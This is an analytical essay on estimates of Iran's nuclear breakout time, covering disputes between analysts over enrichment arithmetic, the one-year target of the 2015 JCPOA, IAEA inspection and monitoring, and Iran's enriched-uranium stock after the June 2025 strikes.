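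An Iranian study shows how far such choices can stretch an estimate. It appeared on a website that presented the government's views on the nuclear programme, and it concluded that Iran would need at least 18 months to produce 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium. Albright and Stricker, in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon*, took it apart step by step:

- The study had raised the work required from 6,000 to 10,000 SWU to allow for inefficiency, having already allowed for it in the output of each centrifuge. Without this double counting, the enrichment would take 6.7 to 10.5 months.
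- It started from natural uranium, although Iran had ample LEU at 3.5%. Using that stock reduces the time to between 2.2 and 3.5 months.
- It counted about 9,000 working IR-1s and ignored a similar number that Iran had installed but not yet started. Using them all halves the time again, to between 1.1 and 1.8 months.
- It allowed at least six months for reconfiguration. Albright and Stricker thought a few weeks more realistic, and ended up with two to three months in all.

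Most of these corrections are hard to dispute, especially the one about the LEU. The one about idle centrifuges is less certain, because centrifuges that have never run may not all work when started.

### The estimates for Iran in 2012

Jones did his calculations for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a research group in Washington. In 2011 he estimated that Natanz could produce enough HEU for a weapon in two months. The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank headed by David Albright, estimated six months. In *Debunking Gregory Jones Again*, Albright and Walrond (2011) complained that Jones had done little more than use a separative work calculator. The Institute had hired a centrifuge expert to model the plant's actual condition, including its breakages and imperfect cascades (a cascade is a group of centrifuges connected so that each stage enriches the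 gas a little further).

Jones replied that he had based the plant's capacity on its actual output, which already reflected its breakages and inefficiencies. This is a good answer for the early enrichment but a weaker one for the later steps, which the plant was not built to perform.

The gap had narrowed by the autumn of 2012. In *Is the West Playing a Game With Iran*, Jones (2012) gives a time of 73 days for Natanz and Iran's two smaller plants. Albright's institute published its estimate on 8 October. *Iran's Enrichment Pace*, from the United States Institute of Peace, reprints part of the summary, which gives at least two to four months for Natanz.

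Both assumed that Iran would use its stocks of LEU at 3.5% and at just under 20%. Jones assumed batch recycling, in which the operators leave the cascades more or less as they are and run the uranium through them several times. The right-hand column below shows how long each step would take if one simply divided the separative work by the capacity of the plants involved:

| Step in Jones's estimate | Feed | Product | Jones's time | Work divided by capacity |
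|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% to 19.7% | 1,550 kg | 131 kg | 33 days | 33 days |
| 19.7% to 55.4% | 227 kg | 39.8 kg | 8 days | 5 days |
| 55.4% to 89.4% | 39 kg | 20 kg | 26 days | 8 days |
| Filling the cascades | | | 6 days | |

(The second step also uses 79 kg that Iran already had at 19.7%, and 19 kg recovered from the tails of the smaller plants.)

The two columns agree for the first step but differ by a factor of three for the last. Jones explains that Iran's cascades taper towards the product end, because a plant that makes reactor fuel takes in a lot of gas and yields relatively little product. When the feed is already highly enriched, much more of it should come out as product, and the narrow end of the cascade can't carry the flow. The final step therefore takes more than a third of the enrichment time, though it is only about 6% of the separative work. Jones had accepted by then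 that a separative work calculation would be inaccurate for these steps, which was much of what the Institute had been saying.

The two estimates still differed partly because Jones assumed a bomb would need 20 kg of HEU and the Institute assumed 25 kg. Scaling Jones's steps up to 25 kg, with the same stocks, gives about 94 days, or just over three months, which is in the middle of the Institute's range. The rest of that range reflects uncertainty about how well the centrifuges would perform, along with the stock of uranium enriched to near 20%. The Institute's quickest estimates, 2 to 2.3 months, relied on some material that Iran was due to convert into another form. Jones thought the near-20% stock mattered less than people supposed. Without any of it, his estimate rose from 73 days to 93. He attributed the danger mainly to the growth of the plant, whose output of 3.5% enriched uranium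 had risen by 60% in a year.

Albright and Walrond also mention an American government estimate of about a year, from around 2010. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, this estimate was longer mainly because officials assumed that Iran would repipe its cascades to suit HEU production, which is slower than batch recycling but more reliable. The disagreement is about what Iranian engineers would choose to do, which can't be resolved by physics.

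For Iran's smaller underground plant at Fordow, the estimates were much further apart. Zarif (2012), in *The Iranian Nuclear Program*, put the time to produce 25 kg there at 4.3 months. The Forward's *Study*, a news report on the Institute's paper, gives at least 21 months. By Jones's figures, the cascades running at Fordow that summer could do about 660 SWU a year. In 4.3 months they would do about 240 SWU, roughly enough to make 25 kg from uranium enriched to near 20%. In 21 months they would do nearly 1,200 SWU, which is about right for a start at 3.5%. This suggests that the estimates differed by a factor of five because they assumed different starting material, which the headline figures did not show.

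Zarif also gives a figure of 1.9 months for 15 kg of HEU at Fordow. This is less than half the time for 25 kg, although the amount of HEU is only 40% smaller, probably because an existing stock of more highly enriched uranium provides a larger share of the material needed for a smaller bomb.

### What inspectors can measure

The most certain inputs are those inspectors can weigh or count. At a declared plant, they can establish the amount and enrichment level of the uranium and the number of installed centrifuges. Analysts can then calculate the plant's capacity from its past production. Jones, for instance, took Natanz's monthly output of 161 kg of uranium enriched to 3.5%, assumed tails of 0.4%, and calculated a capacity of about 7,000 SWU a year. The result depends partly on judgment, because assuming tails of 0.3% would have given about 8,400 SWU a year.

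Published figures can also be too coarse for a precise estimate. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) relied on an IAEA report that put much of Iran's LEU in a single category, between 2% and 4.5% enriched. The paper estimated a breakout time of about 3.5 months, including set-up, if the usable stock averaged 4.5%. If it averaged 3.5%, Iran would not have had quite enough LEU for a weapon and would also have had to enrich some natural uranium, which raised the estimate to 4.6 months.

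Capacity is also hard to verify. In the passage Cochran quotes, Miller points out that the IAEA could not confirm an operator's declared capacity. An operator could understate it, feed in undeclared uranium after the inspectors had left, and build up a secret stock of LEU.

New centrifuge designs are a bigger problem because they have no production record. In 2013 the Institute considered a hidden plant with 3,000 of Iran's more advanced IR-2m machines, but did not know whether each would produce 3 or 5 SWU a year. The breakout time was 4.5 months at 3 SWU and 2.2 months at 5. Inspectors also may not know how many machines a state has in storage. *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, made this point about Iran. The IAEA had counted 19,466 installed centrifuges there, but nobody outside the country could be sure how many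 more there were. Albright and Burkhard found that bringing 1,000 stored IR-2ms back into use could reduce one breakout estimate from 12.4 months to seven or eight.

Analysts have to guess the rest: how many centrifuges would break under the strain of a crash programme, how much HEU the weapon design would need, and how long reconfiguration would take. The Iranian study gave a reconfiguration time of at least six months, while Albright and Stricker report that Iranian officials had spoken of reconnecting cascades in about a day.

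Albright and Burkhard deal with this by explicitly aiming for a "realistic minimum". This is sensible for judging a danger, since a government planning its response would rather be ready too early than too late. But the resulting breakout time is closer to a lower limit than to a forecast, and that limit covers only the plants the analyst knows about. Jones estimated that a secret plant of 2,000 centrifuges, working alongside Natanz, would have cut his breakout time from 73 days to 45. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) notes that the US government's best-known estimate for Iran, the one-year target of 2015, counted only declared plants, although the government thought Iran was more likely to use hidden ones.

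## The one-year target in the 2015 Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), took effect on 16 January 2016, known as Implementation Day. The American negotiators described their main aim as a breakout time of at least a year at Iran's declared plants for at least ten years.

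### Why a year

In April 2015, President Obama put Iran's breakout time at two to three months, according to the American public broadcaster BTPM (2015). Outside estimates were similar or shorter. Albright and Burkhard calculated 2.2 months for just before the deal took effect, when Iran had more than 18,000 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges and enough LEU for about eleven weapons. They put it at close to one month in autumn 2013, before an interim agreement lengthened it. A Washington Institute analysis by Olli Heinonen gave four to six weeks if Iran ran all of its IR-1s, and about three months if it ran only the 9,000 then working.

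Obama wanted a year because, if Iran expelled the inspectors and went for a bomb, "we'd have over a year to respond". Moniz (2015), then energy secretary, made the same case in *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Affairs Committee*, promising "ample time to respond". Levite (2021), a former senior official of Israel's atomic energy commission, agreed in *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?* that a year would have been enough for diplomacy. He thought three months much less promising, because threatened states would assume that Iran already had a secret weapon workshop. The target seems to have been a judgement about how long governments take to act, since nothing changes physically at twelve months.

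### The limits

The EEAS's *Annex I*, the technical text published by the European Union's diplomatic service, contains three limits that together determine the breakout time:

- Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1s, all at Natanz, for ten years.
- It could not enrich uranium above 3.67% for 15 years.
- It could hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that enrichment, or the equivalent in other chemical forms, for 15 years.

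According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran had eliminated 98% of its enriched uranium and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges by Implementation Day. Neither step alone would have been enough to meet the one-year target. The breakout times in the table are the enrichment work needed to produce one significant quantity (27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%), divided by the capacity of the plants. The calculation assumes 0.9 SWU a year from each IR-1 and 0.3% tails, and leaves out set-up time.

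| | Ample LEU at 3.67% | Only 300 kg of hexafluoride at 3.67% |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 IR-1s | 1.4 months | 3.3 months |
| 5,060 IR-1s | 5.1 months | 11.6 months |

The limit on the enrichment level mattered just as much. If Iran had held the same 300 kg at just under 20%, it would have had more than enough feed for a weapon, and its 5,060 centrifuges could have enriched enough of it to weapons grade in about six weeks.

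The annex used separate measures to block the plutonium route. Iran had to disable the core vessel of its unfinished reactor at Arak, rebuild the reactor to a design that would produce little plutonium, and send its spent fuel abroad. Iran also promised that for 15 years it would not reprocess spent fuel or produce or work uranium metal.

### Working out the year

Hexafluoride is about 67.6% uranium by mass, so the permitted 300 kg contained 202.8 kg of uranium. With 0.3% tails, this yields

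$$P = 202.8 \times \frac{0.0367 - 0.003}{0.900 - 0.003} \approx 7.6 \text{ kg}$$

of uranium at 90%, a little over a quarter of what Iran would need. It would have to make the rest from natural uranium:

| Starting material | Feed | Product at 90% | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEU at 3.67% | 203 kg | 7.6 kg | 526 SWU |
| Natural uranium | 4,400 kg | 20.2 kg | 3,889 SWU |
| Total | | 27.8 kg | 4,415 SWU |

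At 0.9 SWU per machine, 5,060 centrifuges do 4,554 SWU a year and need 11.6 months. At 0.8 SWU they need 13.1 months.

The output of the IR-1 is the least certain of these inputs. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran’s Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* derived 0.79 SWU from production records, Heinonen gave a range of 0.75 to 1 SWU, and Iran's long-term plan assumed roughly 1 SWU. Over that range, the estimated breakout time runs from 10.5 to 14 months, so the uncertainty doesn't by itself invalidate the one-year estimate.

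Estimates of one year can rest on very different assumptions, however. The Wisconsin Project also got twelve months for 5,060 centrifuges, but it assumed a weapon needing only about 20 kg of HEU and ignored the permitted LEU. Counting that stock would have cut its estimate to less than nine months. Albright and Burkhard got 12.4 months. They assumed that Iran would reinstall its stored IR-1s at two cascades a month, which shortens the time, and adjusted for Iran's imperfect cascades, which lengthens it. The simple calculation above omits both effects, which roughly cancel.

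### Monitoring

A one-year breakout time gives a year's warning only if inspectors detect the breakout on its first day. In the paper that Cochran quotes, Miller described monthly inspections of ordinary centrifuge plants, each lasting several days. Under the 2015 deal, the IAEA could visit Natanz daily for 15 years. Iran also had to accept instruments that measured enrichment continuously and electronic seals that transmitted their status to inspectors on the site. If operators began enriching above 3.67%, inspectors would probably know within days. Iran could disconnect the instruments or expel the inspectors, but doing so would itself alert the IAEA.

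Iran kept its surplus centrifuges, and the pipes, valves and electrical equipment it had removed from the cascades, in a hall at Natanz under continuous monitoring. It could take out a stored centrifuge only to replace a broken one, and only after the IAEA had confirmed the failure.

Other measures covered the supplies a secret plant would need. The deal allowed inspectors, for 20 years, to count and number every rotor tube (the spinning cylinder of a centrifuge) and bellows (a flexible joint between sections of the rotor), and to monitor the machines that make these parts. For 25 years, they could follow all of Iran's uranium ore concentrate to the plant that converts it for enrichment. To enrich uranium in secret, Iran would have had to get both centrifuges and uranium past this monitoring or obtain them abroad.

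The most disputed provision concerned sites Iran had not declared. If the IAEA suspected secret work at such a site, it could ask for access, and Iran had 14 days to reach an arrangement with the agency. If they could not agree, a commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more days to comply. Five votes were enough, so the United States, the three European states and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

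This makes 24 days in all, whereas the Additional Protocol provides for access in as little as 24 hours. In Senate testimony titled *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015) described the 24 days as a compromise between Iran's demand for three months and the other side's wish for a few days at most. He thought that in that time Iran could probably clear away tests of high explosives, a small centrifuge workshop, or an enrichment plant with tens or at most a few hundred advanced machines, but would struggle to hide a plant with thousands of centrifuges, a reactor or large-scale uranium conversion.

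Iran's record supports both halves of this judgement. In 2003 Iran spent months cleaning the Kalaye Electric workshop, where it had secretly tested centrifuges, but inspectors still found enriched uranium in a ventilation duct. At Lavizan-Shian, another suspect site, Iran demolished the buildings and scraped away the soil, and the IAEA found no nuclear material. A state that expects an inspection can plan a faster clean-up. But the deal at least set a deadline and a penalty for refusal, which the Additional Protocol lacks.

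### The critics' arithmetic

The sharpest dispute was over the stored centrifuges. They included about 1,000 IR-2ms, a more advanced model that does roughly 3.6 SWU a year, four times as much as an IR-1. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran’s Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) put the breakout time at seven months if Iran reinstalled them.

It is easy to see where such a figure comes from. The permitted IR-1s do about 380 SWU a month, and 1,000 IR-2ms would add 300. If Iran installed them at a steady pace over three months, it would reach 4,415 SWU after a little over seven months. The table changes the simple calculation in this and other ways:

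| Assumption | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1s at 0.9 SWU, 27.8 kg of HEU, 0.3% tails | 11.6 months |
| Tails of 0.4% | 10.4 months |
| The 1,044 IR-1s left at Fordow also enrich uranium | 9.6 months |
| Iran reinstalls stored IR-1s at two cascades a month | 9.0 months |
| Iran reinstalls 1,000 IR-2ms over three months | 7.2 months |
| Iran reinstalls both types | 6.4 months |
| 20 kg of HEU for the weapon | 7.7 months |
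| 13 kg of HEU for the weapon | 4.2 months |

The centrifuges at Fordow deserve more attention than they received. The annex banned uranium from the plant for 15 years, but four cascades there kept most of their pipework, so they would probably have been easier to restart than the centrifuges in storage.

Alan Kuperman, the safeguards specialist, went further than the Institute in a June 2015 *New York Times* article, which Daily Alert excerpts. He estimated that the pending deal would leave a breakout time of about three months, compared with a little under two without it. He assumed that Iran would use its stored centrifuges, convert solid enriched uranium back into gas, and build a weapon with 29 pounds (13 kg) of HEU. The simple calculation supports the three-month figure, giving just under three months with 13 kg of HEU and both types of stored centrifuge back in use, even without the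 solid uranium.

In the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, Graham Allison and Gary Samore answered each assumption. They were right about solid uranium, as the final text confirmed by applying the 300 kg limit to other chemical forms as well. They also argued that 25 kg was the agreed standard for the size of a weapon and that most experts expected a first bomb to need more. This is a fair objection to the 13 kg figure, but a weaker one to other figures below 25 kg. The Wisconsin Project based its estimate on an Iraqi design from the 1980s with a 16 kg core, and a similar design had circulated on a black market that Iran had access to. Such a weapon would take about 20 kg, allowing for losses in manufacture.

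Allison and Samore were least convincing on the centrifuges. They wrote that Iran would need weeks or months to reassemble the machines and that inspectors would detect the work immediately. But Iran would still have most of a year to use the machines, and early detection does not slow down a state that has already decided to break out openly. It does alert other governments, which is valuable, but they would have seven months to respond instead of twelve.

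According to Albright and Burkhard, senior Energy Department officials privately acknowledged that their estimate assumed Iran would reinstall only IR-1s, while public defenders of the deal continued to cite twelve months. Iran's later conduct supports the critics, since it put a cascade of IR-2ms back into service soon after it began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. In 2022, when negotiators were trying to revive the deal, JINSA's *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* estimated a breakout time of 4.8 to 6.5 months if Iran could again keep its advanced centrifuges in storage.

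The uranium stock was also disputed. Albright expected the permitted centrifuges to produce about 100 kg of LEU hexafluoride a month, so Iran would regularly have to dilute the surplus or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. A Belfer Center policy brief warned that if the surplus stayed in Iran's inventory, the breakout time would fall to half a year within a few months. On the simple calculation, that drop would take nearly seven months and require a stock of almost a tonne. Such a large excess would be hard for inspectors to miss, but the deal exempted certain reactor fuel from the stock limit, and Albright wanted the United States to refuse almost all further exemptions.

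### The planned expiry

The one-year target was meant to be temporary. The limit on centrifuges was due to end in January 2026, ten years after Implementation Day, and the limits on the uranium stock and enrichment level in January 2031. A confidential Iranian plan set out the details for the first years after 2026. The Associated Press obtained it in 2016, and the Institute for Science and International Security then published it section by section.

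Under this plan, Iran would replace its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s during years 11 to 13, and add one full-size cascade of each of two even newer models. The Institute calculated a total capacity of about 14,600 SWU a year by the end of year 13, roughly three times the starting level. It divided twelve months by three to get a breakout time of four months. Dividing the 4,415 SWU by the annual capacity gives 3.6 months, so the approximation is adequate here. The plan shows that the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* was wrong to say that limits on advanced machines in those years would keep Iran's overall capacity the same.

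From 2031 Iran could also have built up its stock and enriched it further. With plenty of LEU at 3.67%, a plant of 14,600 SWU a year would need about seven weeks to make material for a weapon. Iran talked of eventually reaching 100,000 SWU a year, which would reduce the time to a week plus set-up. Albright told senators that at such speeds inspectors might not notice until Iran had produced enough material for one or two weapons.

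Obama openly acknowledged that breakout time would eventually fall, but he was inconsistent about how far. In the April interview, reproduced in Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework*, he said that by years 13 to 15 breakout times might have "shrunk almost down to zero". In August, as TheBlaze's *Obama* (2015) reported, he said that breakout time after 15 years would be roughly what it was then, "a matter of months". Both answers are defensible, because the outcome depended on how many centrifuges Iran chose to build. The United States left the deal in 2018, long before the schedule could be tested.

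### The rest of the weapon

For weaponization, the Congressional Research Service reports that American intelligence agencies in 2015 also estimated about a year. They assumed that Iran could do both jobs at once, so their estimate for a complete weapon was about one year, not two. As a formula:

$$t_{\text{weapon}} = \max(t_{\text{breakout}},\; t_{\text{weaponization}}) + t_{\text{conversion}}$$

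The last term is included because the HEU must be produced before it can be shaped. The IAEA's conversion time for uranium compounds is one to three weeks.

By the government's own estimates, the deal hardly changed how soon Iran could have a weapon if it started both jobs on the same day. Before the deal, the longer of the two times was the year for weaponization, and afterwards both were about a year.

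The case for a longer breakout time is that enrichment at a declared plant is the last large step inspectors can reliably watch. Weaponization takes place in workshops and laboratories that could be anywhere, and Albright and Burkhard point out that Iran might have been working on it for years without anyone knowing. Once a state has the HEU, it can move the material to such a place, and others might learn nothing more until a test. If Iran had already finished its other preparations, the deal would have lengthened the time it needed to build a weapon from a few months to about a year, or to seven months on the critics' figures.

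It is hard to know how close Iran was to that position. American intelligence judged that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003 without mastering all the necessary technology. Iranian documents that Israeli agents stole in 2018 showed how far the work had gone by 2003. Levite cites an estimate that Iran had come within 18 to 24 months of fielding a nuclear arsenal, assuming it had the material. This is longer than the American estimate partly because an arsenal takes more work than one testable device.

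The deal banned several weaponization activities, including computer simulation of nuclear explosions and the development of suitable detonation systems and neutron sources. But it included no specific procedure for inspecting compliance with the ban, apart from monitoring equipment approved for other uses. According to Levite, the parties never put the ban into effect. Levite thought monitoring it properly could have added more than a year of warning.

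### The hidden plant

The one-year figure did not cover the use of a secret plant, a route that the US government thought more likely and that specialists sometimes call a sneak-out. This route appeals to a state that fears attack because its enemies can't bomb a plant they haven't found.

The small hidden plant in Miller's example could make about a weapon's worth of HEU a year. It would have a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year and need only about 1,000 centrifuges. It would also release very little uranium for inspectors to detect, because centrifuges run under vacuum, so a leak mostly draws air in.

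Iran may have had some of the machines already. Before the deal it had installed six cascades of IR-2ms at Natanz and prepared the hall for twelve more. Albright and Burkhard thought it illogical that Iran would have stopped making centrifuges while preparing space for them, but nobody established how many it had made. They newly estimated a breakout time of about three months for the hidden plant of 3,000 IR-2ms that the Institute had considered in 2013, given enough LEU.

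The limits on declared plants also meant that a secret plant could not get "enough LEU" from them. A weapon needs about 740 kg of uranium at 3.67%, and Iran could keep only 203 kg. Even if Iran diverted the whole stock, which inspectors would soon notice, Miller's plant would need more than ten months. Without the diversion, it would need about 13 months and some six tonnes of natural uranium from outside the monitored supply. The sneak-out was possible but required a secret source of uranium, a secret conversion plant and unrecorded centrifuges, and a mistake in any of these might expose the effort. American and IAEA officials said they were confident of detecting it, but that confidence is difficult to test because an undetected plant leaves no public evidence.

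### A measure for negotiators

A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that breakout time had been "a useful metric to help quantify" American negotiating goals. It suited that purpose because it depends mainly on things inspectors can count, and because it let the parties trade limits on centrifuges against limits on uranium while keeping track of the combined effect. Iran could have run about 5,950 IR-1 centrifuges and still needed a year to break out if it had no LEU, but only about 2,130 if it already had enough LEU for a weapon.

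The measure also understated one benefit of the deal. After using up its LEU on the first weapon, Iran would have needed about 14 months for each additional weapon with the same centrifuges. According to Levite, the stolen archive contained a plan for five weapons. Producing enough HEU for five with 5,060 IR-1s would have taken nearly six years, though Iran would certainly have added machines during that time.

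The one-year target was weaker as a public promise of warning time. It would hold only if Iran left its best available centrifuges in storage while racing to build a bomb, which is hard to believe of a government willing to take that risk. The negotiators could have fixed much of this weakness by having Iran destroy about 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges or send them abroad, as JINSA and Levite later proposed for a revived deal. Otherwise, officials could have promised "seven months to a year". Even seven months would have been at least twice as long as Iran needed before the deal.

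## Iran since 2019: breakout in days, then no inspections

Iran kept to the deal's limits for a year after the United States left it in May 2018, then abandoned them step by step. By March 2022 it needed perhaps a week to enrich enough uranium for a weapon. Inspectors lost daily access to the enrichment plants in 2021, their record of Iran's centrifuges soon after, and all sight of its most highly enriched uranium in June 2025. At each date, timely detection depended on whether inspectors would return before the uranium was ready.

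### What inspectors lost in 2021

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out the deal altogether, along with the Additional Protocol, which it had been applying without ratifying. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a quarterly report dated 31 May, inspectors lost daily access to Natanz and Fordow and could no longer monitor stored centrifuges or check newly made rotor tubes, bellows and uranium ore concentrate. In June 2022 Iran also removed the cameras and other equipment the agency had installed to monitor the deal.

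Ordinary safeguards continued, so inspectors still visited the declared plants and measured enriched uranium once it had left the cascades, although they had to rely on Iran's estimates for some of the material still inside. But they could no longer count the centrifuges Iran was making. The agency concluded that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" (an unbroken record from one check to the next) of centrifuges and their parts, and could never restore it.

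### A week to break out, and a week between visits

In March 2022 a State Department official put Iran's breakout time at as little as one week, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security estimated 12 days. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023) reported this estimate, but its headline is wrong because the 12 days covered only producing the uranium, not building a weapon. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, judged that breakout would take "probably less than one week".

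The 12-day estimate reflects the Institute's own assumptions, 40 kg of uranium at 60% and only three or four cascades of advanced centrifuges, rather than a slowdown in Iran since 2022. Getting 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium out of that stock takes about 67 SWU. Four cascades of 174 machines could do this in 12 days if each machine did just under 3 SWU a year, so the estimate was reasonable. A year later, the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) cut it to about one week for four cascades, citing Iran's growing experience.

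Outsiders can only infer how often IAEA staff visited. Before the deal, the head of the agency's safeguards department told the Middle East news site Al-Monitor (2013) that an inspector visited the enrichment plants about once a week. If Iran diverted uranium to make weapons-grade material, he said, "we would know within a week". If the agency returned to roughly that schedule after February 2021, the interval between visits was about as long as the breakout time. The IAEA's formal timeliness goal for HEU is much longer, at one month.

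The table applies the earlier formula for randomly timed visits. It gives the chance that at least one visit falls between the start of a breakout and the moment the uranium is ready.

| Breakout time | One visit a week on average | One every two weeks | One a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days (September 2023) | 82% | 58% | 33% |
| 7 days (March 2022) | 63% | 39% | 21% |
| 5 days (an example of "less than one week", May 2025) | 51% | 30% | 15% |

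With daily access, inspectors would have detected any of the three within a day or two. As before, a visit on the last day counts as in time in these figures.

Monitoring also differed between the dates. In March 2022 the deal's continuous enrichment monitors were still installed, which may have allowed quicker detection than visits alone would have. By September 2023 Iran had removed them, and during that year it barred about a third of the agency's inspectors. Shortly before the 2025 war, inspectors were at Fordow on 10 June and at the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, but they had last seen the main Natanz plant on 27 May, 17 days before the bombing began. By the DIA's estimate, that was long enough for two breakouts, but Iran would first have had to bring in 60% uranium from elsewhere, because the main plant was making only 5% material. Inspectors might have noticed the transfer.

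The Institute warned in 2023 and 2024 that a breakout would be hard to detect promptly if Iran delayed inspectors' access. A refused visit is a warning, but an ambiguous one, because Iran could have blamed a delay of a few days on an accident or a security alert. That delay would have covered most of the time it needed for a breakout.

### Fordow, December 2024

The agency recognised the problem and tried to speed up its inspections. In late 2024 Iran was about to feed two linked cascades at Fordow with uranium enriched to 20% instead of 5%, which would raise its output of 60% uranium to more than 34 kg a month. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, put the earlier rate at five to seven kg a month. *IAEA’s December 6th Update on Iran* (Albright and Burkhard, 2024) reports that on 2 December the IAEA asked Iran to wait until the agency had worked out and introduced additional safeguards, but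 that Iran began preparing the new pipework the next day and started production on 5 December.

The agency then warned that it needed more frequent and intensive checks to detect in time any enrichment beyond the declared level. The risk was real because Iran could quickly reset one of the two cascades to a different enrichment level. Albright and Burkhard calculated that Fordow could make 10 to 11 kg of weapons-grade uranium a month even without drawing on the existing 60% stock. By 11 December Iran had agreed to the stricter regime, although Iran International's *Iran agrees to tougher oversight at nuclear site, IAEA reports* (2024) noted that the inspections would not be daily. The plant had by then run in its new mode for six days, about as long as a breakout would have taken, with only temporary extra measures.

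### Why Iran did not break out

Iran could have broken out at almost any time in the three years before June 2025, but did not. The most practical reason is probably that enriched uranium is only part of a weapon. In April 2022 a State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that Iran would need about a year for weaponization. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, said Iran would need "several months" to produce an actual weapon. A breakout would therefore have given Iran a week's head start, followed by months in which others could discover the missing material and attack.

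According to *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, Israel's Mossad thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days, while American analysts thought a deliverable weapon would take at least three months.

Iran also had little to gain from enriching early. When enrichment takes a week and weaponization takes months, a state that wants a bomb does better to finish the slow, easily hidden weaponization work before starting the fast, visible enrichment. So the absence of a breakout is weak evidence about Iran's intentions. Evidence about weaponization counts for more, and it was mixed. American intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, and Grossi later said that the IAEA had seen no sign of a structured weapons programme. But CSIS cites reports that by March 2024 Iran had been doing computer modelling and experiments that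 would shorten weaponization.

*Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), argues from its reading of American intelligence that Iran was content with "nuclear threshold status". Being visibly close to a bomb was supposed to deter Israel and the United States without the risks of building one. This fits the record, including Iran's willingness to accept more inspections at Fordow. It also fits the Arms Control Association's view that a government decides whether to build a weapon by weighing threats, drawbacks and benefits, whatever its breakout time. The policy failed because Israel saw Iran's threshold status itself as a growing threat and attacked.

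### The strikes of June 2025

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. Iran had been running three known enrichment plants, with more than 20,000 centrifuges in 125 full-sized cascades. In the September edition of *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA concluded from satellite images that the attacks had destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant, apparently hit the underground halls at Natanz directly, and very significantly damaged Fordow. According to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025), the Institute for Science and International Security counted nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action and saw "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants. The bombs also hit workshops for centrifuge parts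 and the area at Isfahan where Iran had installed equipment for making uranium metal. Iran would therefore probably need longer to enrich uranium and to turn it into weapon components.

The attacks also ended the inspections. On 13 June Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer of material. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran terminated the agreement ten weeks later.

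By late February 2026, inspectors had made at least one visit to every undamaged site that held nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). They have not returned to any of the bombed sites. At the end of July 2025, the agency told Iran that the check on its HEU was overdue under the one-month timeliness goal. The agency thus still uses the timeliness goals, even though the 2022 glossary no longer lists them.

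### 440.9 kilograms of what?

The agency estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of material enriched up to 60%. It had verified 432.9 kg of this and estimated the rest from the plants' past operation. The Congressional Research Service describes the 440.9 kg as uranium hexafluoride. If that were right, it would contain only about 300 kg of uranium.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) lists the 440.9 kg as part of a total of 9,040.5 kg "of uranium in the form of UF6", so the figure is the mass of the uranium alone, and the gas weighs about 650 kg. The two are easy to confuse because the agency reports production by the weight of the gas and stocks by the weight of the uranium. For instance, its May 2025 report lists a quarter's production of 60% enriched hexafluoride at Iran's two plants as 185.8 kg, and the stock table lists the same material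 as 125.4 kg of uranium.

One significant quantity (SQ) at 60% enrichment is about 41.7 kg of uranium, so the stock of 440.9 kg amounts to ten and a half SQs. If 440.9 kg were the mass of the uranium hexafluoride gas rather than of the uranium in it, the stock would be about seven SQs. Grossi's statement that the stock could be enough for ten bombs agrees with the larger figure.

The uranium's current location is less clear. In March 2026 Grossi said the agency believed more than half was at Isfahan, in tunnels where Iran had stored it before the war. The rest is presumably at Fordow and Natanz. Iran's foreign minister said that month that the material was "under the rubble" and that Iran had no plan to recover it. PISM found no sign in satellite images that Iran had recovered any. But the IAEA had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels before February 2026 and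 could not tell what it was for.

### The plant nobody has seen

On 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, Iran wrote to the agency that it planned to set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency replied the same day that inspectors would visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning and they never went.

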